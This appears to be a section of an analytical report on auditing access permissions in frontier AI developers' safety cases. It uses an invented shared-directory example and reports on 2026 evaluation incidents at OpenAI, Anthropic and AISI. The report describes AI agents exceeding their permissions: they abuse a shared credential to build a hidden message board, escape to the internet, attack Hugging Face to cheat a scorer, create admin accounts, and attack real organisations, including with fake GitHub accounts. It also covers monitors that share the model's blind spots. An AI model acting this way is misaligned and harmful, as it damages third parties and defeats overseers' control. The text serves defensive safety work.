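Anthropic's exposure of unpublished drafts in March 2026 affected much less. Nolan's *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026), a Fortune article, reports that the company's website system made every uploaded file public unless somebody set it to private. Alexandre Pauwels, a University of Cambridge security researcher who examined the files for Fortune, found close to 3,000 that Anthropic had not published on its news or research pages. People could retrieve the files without logging in, and they included details of an unreleased model and of a private event for chief executives.

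Anthropic attributed the exposure to "human error in the CMS [content management system] configuration". Fortune (2026) repeated that explanation in a second article and reported that Anthropic had closed public access. The explanation agrees with what outside security professionals told Nolan after analysing the data. Anthropic also said that the files didn't involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture, but only its own statement supports this.

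If that statement is right, the fault belongs only in the matrix's row for leaks. The reports describe people reading files, with no sign that anyone could alter training data, code or evaluation results. Closing access to the website's files therefore dealt with the whole fault. An auditor should still check whether other tools at the company make files public by default, since the same setting elsewhere could expose something more sensitive.

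Days later, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, as Nolan (2026) reported in a separate article. The two leaks are one common-cause failure only if they share a mechanism, and their closeness in time isn't evidence that they do.

### When other layers are enough

Many security engineers would say that this is why companies build defences in layers. Every safeguard fails sometimes, and a single fault is tolerable if others remain. In the invented matrix, this is a good answer for leaks. Suppose the limit on outside connections fails 5 percent of the time and the other figures are the same as before. Without the directory fault, a leak succeeds with probability

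0.05 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0005.

With the fault, two safeguards remain and the probability is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percent. This is 20 times the probability without the fault, but no higher than the probabilities for the other pathways when everything worked. A developer could reasonably accept it for the few days that a careful repair takes.

Anthropic's pilot report contains a better version of the argument. Anthropic expected that detecting a handful of unambiguous sabotage attempts could lead it to remove the model from key deployments, modify it heavily or monitor it far more closely, so an alert on one pathway would help protect the others. In the worked example, three monitors that each catch 80 percent of attempts will catch at least one of three attempts 99.2 percent of the time, even when the directory fault has removed every access barrier. Anthropic also thought most harm from targeted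 sabotage could be reversed if someone caught it reasonably quickly.

Both arguments hold only if the remaining layers fail for different reasons. If the three monitors always miss the same attempts, the chance that at least one of them catches a given attempt falls from 99.2 to 80 percent. If they all use a log that the attacker can edit, that chance could be close to zero. Detection also helps less when the harm is hard to reverse, for example if a document has already reached the internet.

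An extra layer can even add a new way to fail. NASA's handbook gives the example of two amplifiers connected in parallel. If one stops conducting, the other keeps the system working, but a short circuit in either disables the whole system. The second amplifier therefore protects against one kind of failure but increases exposure to another. Security monitors can have the same effect. A monitor that checks every dataset needs an account that can read every dataset, and that account also needs protection.

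The Microsoft case is harder to classify because some protections failed separately and others failed together. Three layers failed for different reasons: the token bypassed the private setting, somebody extended the expiry date, and the scanner's finding was dismissed. Layers can fail without sharing a cause if nobody notices that the first one has failed. Protection against reading and protection against writing failed together because they depended on the same token.

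Carlucci and colleagues point to a dependency that a diagram of the technical controls might omit, namely the people who write the policies those controls enforce. The public documents they examined describe access controls, lists of permitted commands, automatic invariant tests and sandboxes, but not who writes their policies. The developers may well have people in this role and not have mentioned them. But if one team writes all four policies, its mistaken belief about who controls the job account could affect all four. Carlucci and colleagues also note that code review assesses individual changes and not their cumulative effect, and that everyday practice can gradually erode the independence of safeguards.

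Auditors can test the layers by marking one column of the matrix as failed, checking which safeguards remain in each row, and repeating this for every other column. For each pathway, they should count only safeguards that don't share an account, a log or a policy with the one that failed. If the first column of the invented matrix fails, the limit on outside connections remains as a safeguard against leaks because it doesn't depend on the job account. Targeted sabotage, code backdoors and data poisoning each have one monitor left, but all three monitors use the job log. The auditors therefore can't say whether those pathways have any working safeguard until they find out who can edit that log.

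## How assumed boundaries failed in the 2026 evaluation incidents

The shared directory is an invented example, but in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that their real infrastructure permitted more than they had assumed. All three were testing how well AI models could hack, and in each case agents attacked or tried to attack real systems that weren't part of the test.

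| Organisation | What it believed | What its infrastructure permitted | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents could install software, but couldn't contact each other or reach the internet | Both, through one shared service | Software vulnerabilities, plus permissions that let agents exchange messages |
| Anthropic | A partner's test machines had no internet access | Open internet access | Wrong network configuration |
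| AISI | Agents with internet access would attack only a simulated network | Contact with real people and organisations | A permission wider than the task needed |

### One service behind two boundaries

In August, OpenAI published a technical report on its incident. Each test run had its own container, an isolated environment for running programs, with separate controls on its network connections. Agents often needed to install software packages, so OpenAI ran an internal service that supplied them, and the containers didn't need to contact the public internet themselves.

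This is a common and sensible design, but every agent needed access to the service, and the service could fetch files from outside. Like Hardy's compiler, it acted for users who had fewer rights than it did. Both the separation between agents and their separation from the internet depended on the service.

The separation between agents failed first, without any software flaw. OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential so that they could install packages. In May, agents began using it to leave each other notes in the package service, and the notes grew into a message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the service wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate, and the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough to post messages on the main board that agents used in July. The settings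 allowed agents to communicate, although nobody had decided that they should be able to.

The internet boundary failed because of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone do what a system is supposed to forbid. Some of these flaws were unknown until the agents found them. Exporting the permissions wouldn't have revealed them, and changing a setting wouldn't necessarily have fixed them.

An audit could still have shown how much depended on the service. If auditors had marked it as failed, as in the earlier matrix, they would have found a possible common-cause failure without knowing of any specific software flaw. The shared credential would have been even easier to find, because it would have appeared in the inventory as one identity used by many agents.

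### The repair that lasted two days

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

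The service went down on 4 July under heavy agent activity. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaw it had found. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, an agent reached the public internet again, and by that afternoon agents had a new message board.

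The repair dealt with the known flaw but left both boundaries dependent on the same service. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet appreciate the message board or its significance, although other staff had seen it in May and June. An auditor who interviewed all of them might have put the facts together sooner.

METR found that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began on 8 July. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898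 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among these 198.

METR also found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This is a problem for any safety case that rates the difficulty of sabotage by what one agent can do in one session, because that rating assumes agents can't share their work. Such a safety case may therefore depend on the boundary between agents, even if neither side of it holds anything secret.

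Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to the agents on 20 July while investigating an alert about other agents' activity on its own systems. During the clean-up, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. An inventory based on lists of staff and approved programs would have missed all 22.

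METR's evidence has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and said the agents were often unreliable. Their remit did not cover the events in May, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. The account of the missed warnings and the first repair therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, though the company had little reason to make itself look worse.

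### Test machines that were supposed to be offline

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

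All six runs used exercises from Irregular, an outside partner. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open without either knowing. The models didn't need a vulnerability to get out. Anthropic itself contrasted this with OpenAI's case, writing that its own models had used "an open path".

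Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, obtaining credentials and gaining access to several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

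This was the easiest of the three faults to find in advance. A tester could have tried to open a harmless web page from inside each test machine before the exercise began. Anthropic acknowledged that live monitoring and careful checks of every route to the internet would have helped. The sentence in the prompt may have made the assumption look like an established fact, but it only described the setup Anthropic intended. When two companies share an environment, the inventory should record who checked the connection and when.

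### The incident that the first review missed

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and disclosed it on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, during another of the same partner's exercises.

The first review had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic had to know which machines could reach the internet to decide which runs to examine, and it had been wrong about that. The second review was less exposed to this error because Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of actual internet use, such as public web addresses. Claude then examined the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This result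 is fairly reassuring, but its reliability depends on how well Claude recognises this kind of behaviour in transcripts from other Claude models.

Before the January incident became public, US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January incident strengthens this criticism because it went unnoticed for about seven months.

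Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models kept stating that everything around them was simulated. By September, it thought the models had read the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless. Researchers edited what Mythos 5 could see at points in the transcript and reran it from there. Making it clearer that the internet was real didn't meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

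Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The model and its monitor would have made the same mistake, so a safety case shouldn't count them as independent safeguards. Anthropic reported that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour.

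METR agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend, and with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period in question. It doesn't appear to have published findings from that investigation yet. METR published a report about Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that the report concerns the company's use of AI in research and is separate from the investigation.

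### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. Its case therefore involved no hidden route. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

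Mythos 5's task was to retrieve data from a simulated network. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, when it couldn't do this, it looked for a solution on GitHub. It submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to persuade the owner to accept it, but the attempt failed. In a technical paper quoted by Willison (2026), AISI wrote that to the best of its knowledge the agents' actions caused no real-world harm. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic later assessed the behaviour as severe.

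An ordinary permissions audit could easily have passed this arrangement. The auditor would have found that the agents had internet access, asked AISI, and learned that this was intentional. But "internet access" covers reading a public page, downloading a tool, opening an account and sending code to a stranger, and the exercise may have needed only the first two. A list of approved websites wouldn't fully separate these actions, because people both read and submit code on GitHub. To apply least privilege, the inventory would have to record which actions an agent may take at each destination.

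Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Some evidence suggests that clearer instructions might have been enough. When Anthropic added clues to Opus 4.7's transcripts that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software from its coding product could cut its models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1 percent of the original rate.

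Mythos 5 was less responsive. TecnoAndroid reports that its rate of attacks didn't fall even when AISI stated explicitly that a real person was on the other side. Even a hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. Clear instructions take little effort and are worth giving, but a safety case should treat them as a reason to expect fewer attempts, not as a boundary.

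According to Cyber Daily, AISI detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and started investigating within an hour. One plausible reason it noticed so quickly is that it knew its agents were online and was watching the traffic. An organisation that believes a network is closed has less reason to monitor what leaves it.

### How far the evidence applies to ordinary use

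All three organisations had switched off safeguards that accompany released models, and the tasks were to break into computers. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype trained to be unusually persistent. The incidents are therefore little evidence of how often a deployed model would try something similar. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. OpenAI reported that the automatic reviewer in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. Both companies ran these checks on their own products, after they knew what had happened.

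The findings about infrastructure depend less on the test conditions. Removing a safety filter may make a model more likely to look for a way out, but it doesn't connect a machine to the internet. The earliest episodes at OpenAI also occurred outside hacking tests. In May, one agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet and another needed a protein database, and both began looking for ways around their limits when they couldn't get the files.

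The incidents also have different implications for a developer's own threat pathways. Anthropic's tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI gained access to credentials for internal services that manage the company's secrets and identities, which is much closer to what a model would need for a rogue internal deployment. Neither company reported that a model had copied its own weights.

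### What each organisation changed

OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment. It is restricting outbound connections to approved destinations and requiring high-risk model code to run in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network isolation. Technical controls are meant to prevent a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI is also developing a more active kind of invariant test, with tools that use its models to check repeatedly that important restrictions still hold.

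These changes address the fault directly, because OpenAI now designs the environment to assume that any single service may fail. However, some high-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service. An auditor should examine that service first, since it is also shared and sits between agents and the outside world. The auditor should also check whether the same administrators or credentials control both layers of isolation.

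OpenAI also changed its rules for responding to alerts. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under this rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but it designed that monitoring with hindsight.

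Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July and, as Nolan (2026) reported, paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. On 31 August it announced new rules for outside testers and changes to containment and monitoring. It also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Partners must now meet set requirements before running unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards, which should make it clearer who is responsible for closing a connection.

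Anthropic also added tests of the behaviour, including a misconfigured exercise that has no permitted solution. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is an improvement, but 30 percent is still far too high to rely on the model's restraint if the network is open.

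AISI ended its tests after detecting the activity and later decided to run future evaluations without an internet connection, as TecnoAndroid reported. This will make the tests less realistic, and AISI may learn less about what models can do with online tools. Anthropic believed its own evaluations already had no internet connection, so someone at AISI will need to try to reach the internet from inside each test machine before an exercise starts.

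## Re-rating pathways, choosing repairs and keeping the case current

In July 2026, OpenAI repaired only the known flaw in its package service, and agents were back on the internet within two days. A developer is less likely to repeat this mistake if it treats a permissions fault as a problem with its whole safety case. Staff first limit the access, preserve the logs and check whether anyone used the fault. They then re-rate every pathway that relied on the faulty control, repair the control, add an invariant test and amend the safety case.

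In the earlier invented example of the shared directory, 400 researchers and their agents can edit the job account's nightly scripts, despite the safety case's claim that only two engineers control that account.

### The first day

Before anyone changes a setting, an engineer exports the group's membership, the directory's permissions and the job schedule. The export takes a few minutes, and without it nobody could later tell who had access on the day of the discovery.

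Administrators then suspend the nightly job, which is enough to separate the directory from the dataset. The company loses one day's new data and scores, but removing everyone's write access to the directory would interrupt the work of hundreds of people. The administrators also replace every password and key that the job account could read, because someone who had edited a script might have copied them, and the copies would still work after the job stopped.

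Meanwhile, the engineer copies the job log, the directory's backups and the transcripts of agent sessions to storage that neither the job account nor the research group can change. While doing this, she finds that the job account had permission to edit its own log, which answers the question the auditors had left open in their matrix.

### Did anyone use the fault?

Suppose the research group gained its access 500 nights ago, but backups of the scripts go back only 90 nights. The auditors compare each backup with the approved version and find only harmless edits, but this check covers just 18 percent of the period. The job log covers all of it, but the auditors can't rely on the log because an attacker could have altered it.

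Repeating the work is a better test than checking the log. If the raw data still exists, the team can rerun the approved scripts and compare the output with the stored dataset, then recalculate the evaluation results and compare those too. A match is good evidence that nobody tampered with the data or results, whatever the log contains. Repeating the work can't detect leaks, because reading a document doesn't change the output. The auditors should therefore decide separately for each pathway whether they have found misuse, ruled it out or can't tell.

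The phrase "no evidence of misuse" could mean either of the last two answers. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic stated that it had detected no incident that could conceivably involve an AI pursuing a seriously misaligned goal. The company did not discover until August that an early version of the same model had broken into outside systems in January. Whether that incident fits the description is debatable, but the February statement could only cover what Anthropic had noticed by then.

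### New ratings for five pathways

The ratings below are invented. They cover access controls and monitoring together and use Anthropic's scale of weak, moderate and strong, with "none" added for a pathway that has no dependable safeguard left.

| Pathway | In the safety case | While the fault was open | After the repair | Reason for the final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Moderate | None | Moderate | Recalculated results match the stored ones |
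| Code backdoors | Moderate | None | Weak | Scripts from 410 nights no longer exist |
| Data poisoning | Moderate | None | Moderate for rebuilt data, weak for the rest | Some of the raw data no longer exists |
| Leaks | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Nobody can tell whether an agent read and sent documents earlier |
| Self-exfiltration | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | The job account can't read the weights |

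The first three pathways fall to "none" because their monitors all used the editable log, while leaks keep the limit on outside connections.

The repair prevents new misuse but can't show whether anyone used the fault earlier, so some ratings end up lower than they were originally. A developer that restored every rating on the day of the repair would be claiming to know that nobody had used the fault.

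The overall conclusion may hold. Anthropic rated lack of propensity as a strong mitigating factor for data poisoning in both of its reports, and an open directory doesn't make a model dangerous if the model is very unlikely to try to poison data. But while the directory was open, the argument about data poisoning depended almost entirely on the model's alignment. The safety case should record this, even if the overall rating stays the same.

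### Repairing the directory and testing the repair

The engineers can leave the directory open to all 400 researchers and make the job account run only scripts that match an approved copy. Researchers then wait for a reviewer only when they want to change the nightly job. A different account should write the log. The engineers can also split the job account in two, one for training data and one for evaluation results. They don't need to do this to close the current fault, but it makes another fault of the same size less likely, because a fault in one account wouldn't affect both.

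The new invariant test checks that nobody without approval can change what the job account runs. The engineers should first run the test on the settings they exported on the day of the discovery. Those settings are known to be faulty, so if the test passes on them, it doesn't work. Once it fails on the old settings and passes on the new ones, the engineers can restart the job and schedule the test to run every night.

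The safety case used to state that "only two engineers control the job account". The amended version could read: "Since 20 April, the job account has run only scripts that one of two named engineers approved. A nightly test checks this. For 500 nights before the discovery, 400 people could change the scripts, and scripts from 410 of those nights no longer exist." The new text is less reassuring, but a reviewer can check every part of it.

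### Which repair comes first?

An audit will usually find several faults, and the number of pathways each one affects is only a rough guide to their order. The developer also needs to estimate how far each repair would reduce the risk and how much work it would cost researchers. For a set of repairs *R*, the benefit is

*B*(*R*) = Σ *w*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ(*R*)),

where *p*ᵢ is the present chance that an attempt on pathway *i* succeeds, *p*ᵢ(*R*) is the chance after the repairs, and *w*ᵢ reflects how serious success would be.

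Suppose the auditors also have to deal with the 12 old write permissions on the training dataset, and with 600 employees who can read nearly all internal documents. The table gives every pathway the same weight. It reuses the invented probabilities from the earlier worked example, in which an attempt succeeds 20 percent of the time without an access barrier and 1 percent with one. It also assumes that the log has already moved to a separate account.

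| Repair | Pathways improved | Total reduction | Staff time in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory only | 3 | 39 percentage points | 20 hours |
| The 12 old permissions only | 0 | 0 | 1 hour |
| Directory and old permissions | 4 | 58 percentage points | 21 hours |
| Narrower access to documents | 1 | 15 percentage points | 600 hours |

Removing the 12 old permissions does not by itself reduce the chance of successful data poisoning, because an agent can still alter the dataset through the directory. Once the directory is closed, the same hour of work reduces that chance by 19 percentage points. Scoring each fault separately would have put the old permissions at the bottom of the list, so auditors should group the faults that lead to the same resource and consider their repairs together.

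Narrowing access to documents looks like a poor choice here, though that depends on the weights. Researchers with broad access also help keep the company safe by noticing odd results and suspicious jobs. Both of Anthropic's reports treat it as a warning sign if fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility into a model's behaviour in a relevant deployment. A repair that stopped most researchers from seeing what agents do could weaken one safeguard while strengthening another. Removing write access rarely has this drawback.

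Anthropic's pilot report lists ten possible projects, mainly to help the company set its own priorities. The company estimated that automatic monitoring across most internal use, with the power to intervene, could reduce the risks by more than a factor of ten, and that ready-made monitors for experimental agents could reduce them by up to half. These figures are the company's judgements, and it gave no estimates for individual pathways. None of the ten projects would narrow anyone's access, and the file-permissions issue that Bowman mentioned isn't among them. This may be partly because monitoring is easier to introduce than access restrictions in a company whose researchers rely on broad access.

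### When a monitor can replace a repair

Some repairs take months, and the developer may propose to monitor the access in the meantime. In the directory example, this would be acceptable if the monitor compared each script with an approved copy before the job started, ran under a separate account and could hold the job. A monitor that read the job account's editable log would have the same weakness it was meant to cover.

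Whether a monitor is enough also depends on timing. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI monitors about 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic, with reviews arriving about 30 minutes later. That is soon enough to catch poisoned data if training on it starts the next day, because the team can delete the data, but too late to stop a document that leaves the network in half a second. The developer may therefore accept a monitor for one pathway and insist on a repair for another, even when both depend on the same fault.

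A monitor can also share a weakness with the model it watches. In 2025, Anthropic's supervisor for Claude Code usually ran on the same model as the agent. The company had checked that this model caught synthetic attacks roughly as well as a weaker one did, and it thought Opus 4 was very unlikely to overlook clear misbehaviour on purpose. Using the same model was reasonable if the alignment evidence was right, but otherwise the agent and its monitor might have failed together. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used Opus 4.5 as the supervisor, but it said the two models were trained similarly, so they are only partly independent.

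### When a report stops applying

Anthropic ended the pilot report with a list of claims and examples of events that would cast doubt on whether the report applied, unless further investigation resolved the matter. The Opus 4.6 report has a similar list. The most relevant entries differ as follows.

| Claim | Event named in the pilot | Event named in the Opus 4.6 report |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors are difficult to insert and use | A comparable model proves able to insert an effective backdoor | A comparable model's backdoor can persist undetected in production code, or Anthropic discovers further security weaknesses that make undetected backdoors seem more feasible |
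| Weights are difficult to steal | A comparable model proves able to exfiltrate weights or similarly protected data | The same, or Anthropic discovers further security weaknesses that make undetected exfiltration seem more feasible |
| Safeguards outside the model can cope with its abilities | No separate entry | A new model becomes dramatically better at subtle harmful action |
| No other major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Anthropic learns that one does and can't or doesn't stop it | No entry |

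The two additions about security weaknesses matter because the pilot's events required a demonstration by a model. Anthropic had no direct evaluations of whether an Opus 4 agent could steal its weights, so it could not have seen a model succeed at one. If an engineer had discovered that hundreds of people could read the weights, Anthropic would not have had to revisit the claim under the pilot's list. Under the Opus 4.6 wording, it has to reconsider when it discovers "further weaknesses in our security controls", whether or not a model has exploited them.

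The new wording still leaves the company to decide whether a weakness makes an attack "seem more tractable", and the list sets no deadline for deciding. The additions also cover only backdoors and the theft of weights. The shared directory would qualify because someone could hide a backdoor in its scripts, but a fault that exposed only a training dataset would match none of the listed events. Anthropic presents these events as examples, so it could still respond to such a fault. A developer that wanted a clearer rule could require a new assessment whenever an audit disproves a claim that the safety case depends on.

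The addition probably carried over into the company-wide risk report that Anthropic published the same month, since it called the Opus 4.6 report "nearly identical in content" to the section on sabotage. Anthropic has since shown that it will change a rating after bad news. According to ai.rud.is, findings about hacking also led to changes in the August report's appendices on monitoring and weight security. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept the alignment risk at "low" and again cited increased uncertainty after the incidents. It attributed this uncertainty to model behaviour in hacking tests rather than to any discovery that its own permissions were too broad.

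### What "does not change" leaves out

The pilot also shows how easily a developer can carry a security claim over from one model to the next. To extend the pilot's conclusions to Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reviewed 13 load-bearing claims. For six of them, including those about backdoors and weight theft, its only explanation was that the claim "does not change with the release of Opus 4.1".

This is reasonable as a statement about the release. Deploying a new model doesn't alter a firewall or a group's membership, and Anthropic described Opus 4.1 as only a moderate improvement. It also called the exercise a worked example, not a precise template. But a reader can't tell from the sentence whether the permissions had changed since the last check. An auditor would want a second sentence, such as "we repeated the access tests on 1 August, and they passed".

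A control that stays the same may become less effective when a better model arrives. The pilot's monitor, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, caught 50 percent of synthetic sessions with subtle attacks. By February 2026, an Opus 4.5 monitor caught 91 percent on what appears to be the same kind of test. Anthropic didn't give the later monitor's false-alarm rate, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The monitored model had also improved, and the rating for monitoring against targeted sabotage stayed at moderate.

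### How access drifts between reports

The pilot took about six months, and it mainly describes Anthropic's situation in early summer 2025. The company stopped collecting evidence on 20 August and finalised the report 67 days later, on 26 October. In between, it released two models that the report didn't cover. Part of the delay was for outside review, which improved the report but left it more out of date. thezvi gives the August 2026 report a coverage date of 15 July, a lag of about a month. Anthropic evidently included some later information, because the rating reflects incidents that it disclosed at the end of July.

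Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. Suppose a developer makes 200 changes to access each week, and one in 5,000 breaks a claim in its safety case. Over 26 weeks it makes 5,200 changes, and the chance that at least one of them breaks a claim is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^5,200 ≈ 65 percent.

Reporting every 13 weeks reduces the chance to about 41 percent per report. A nightly invariant test could reveal such changes within a day rather than at the next report, though only those it covers, and it wouldn't prevent them.

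The changes may also push in the same direction. Carlucci and colleagues, a team from the University of Oxford, the AI risk organisation SaferAI and elsewhere, examined this possibility in their study of a generic frontier developer. They worked from public documents and applied three methods from older safety-critical industries:

- Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) looks for gaps in how an organisation says it will control a system.
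- Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) asks how each control action could become unsafe, for example because an order to stop an agent arrives too late.
- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) asks whether ordinary variations in people's work could combine into a hazard even though nothing has broken.

Using STECA, the team found four kinds of decision for which the public record names no responsible person or team, although companies may have one internally: keeping access policy up to date, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting a model. The documents identify someone who can temporarily expand a deployment before an audit is complete, but nobody with the matching authority to reduce it. In the directory example, nobody was responsible for how the settings combined. A developer could avoid this by naming an owner for each access rule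 the safety case depends on and letting that person suspend a job without getting agreement from every team that uses it.

The FRAM analysis describes how the problem could grow. It divides the work into six functions, one of which sets policies, permissions and constraints for four others. Over several months, staff might grant more exceptions, remove monitoring rules that had never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while agents submit more code. Each decision would be defensible, but the pressure to work faster and avoid false alarms would weaken several safeguards at once. This would be a common-cause failure with no single faulty setting for an auditor to find.

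The study also identifies a weak point in the directory's repair. Reviewers often read an agent's explanation of a change before or alongside the code, so they may only confirm the agent's stated intent. The two engineers who approve scripts would do better to read the code first.

Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they can't show that this drift is happening at any company. They also used a language model to suggest some of the candidate patterns. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it is unsuitable for an agent that deliberately tries to evade its controls. But a developer can check for the drift with little effort. The researchers' suggested measures include the number and age of permission exceptions, and the time between an alert and someone's intervention. If a company had 40 exceptions in January and 90 in June, and the typical exception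 was three times as old, its auditors should investigate even if a manager had approved every one.

### Safety cases before training continues

An assessment written around the time of a model's release comes too late for faults that matter during training. Two of OpenAI's agents looked for ways around their limits in training runs in May 2026, long before anyone would have written a safety case for releasing those models. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has deployed externally, but covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from models circumventing oversight.

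In September, OpenAI went further by proposing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that safety cases should cover containment before frontier training runs continue. A permissions audit would have to take place before or during a run. Auditors would need to know which machines the training environment can reach, which credentials it contains and who can change its network rules. They would also have to repeat the tests whenever engineers changed the environment.

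This would give an audit finding much more influence than it would have in a report months later, but it would also make reporting a fault more disruptive. Suspending the nightly job in the directory example would lose a day's data, whereas holding a frontier training run could leave thousands of processors idle. Managers would have a strong reason to decide that a fault was minor. The developer should therefore decide before the run, when nobody yet knows how much a pause would cost, which failed tests will stop it and who can restart it.

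## Independent review, disclosure and legal duties

Managers have a motive to play down a costly fault, and readers of the safety case can't see the settings for themselves. Outside reviewers can help with both problems, provided they see enough of the developer's systems to check its claims.

### What a reviewer needs to see

After the repair in the directory example, the developer claims in the safety case that the job account runs only scripts approved by one of two named engineers. How far a reviewer can confirm this depends on what the developer provides.

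| What the reviewer receives | What the reviewer can learn | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The public report | What the developer claims | In any way, because the reviewer can't check it |
| The unredacted report and written answers | What the developer's staff believe, and why | The staff are sincerely mistaken |
| Exports that the developer selected | What those settings allow | The fault involves a system the developer left out |
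| Read access to every relevant system's settings | Who should be able to change the scripts | The machines don't enforce the settings |
| Test accounts as well | Whether those accounts can change the scripts | A route nobody tested exists, or someone changes a setting the next day |

A developer that selects the exports itself can mislead a reviewer without meaning to. In the directory example, a developer that thought the storage policy was enough evidence would have sent only the policy, which didn't show the original fault. Reviewers therefore need to choose what they examine. They also need the right to publish when they ran their tests and what they couldn't check, because readers may otherwise assume that the review was complete and is still current.

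### METR's checklist and its one interview

METR began its formal review of Anthropic's pilot report on 20 August 2025. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted text, sample data from its alignment tests and a draft review by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer.

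METR published the ten main assumptions but not Anthropic's answers. The assumptions concern the model's training, its written reasoning, its behaviour in tests and the quality of METR's access to it. One is that nobody had trained the model to silently hide a dangerous ability. None is about who can read the weights, write to training data or merge code. METR then asked for more detail on five subjects, including the accuracy of Anthropic's monitors, but permissions were not among them.

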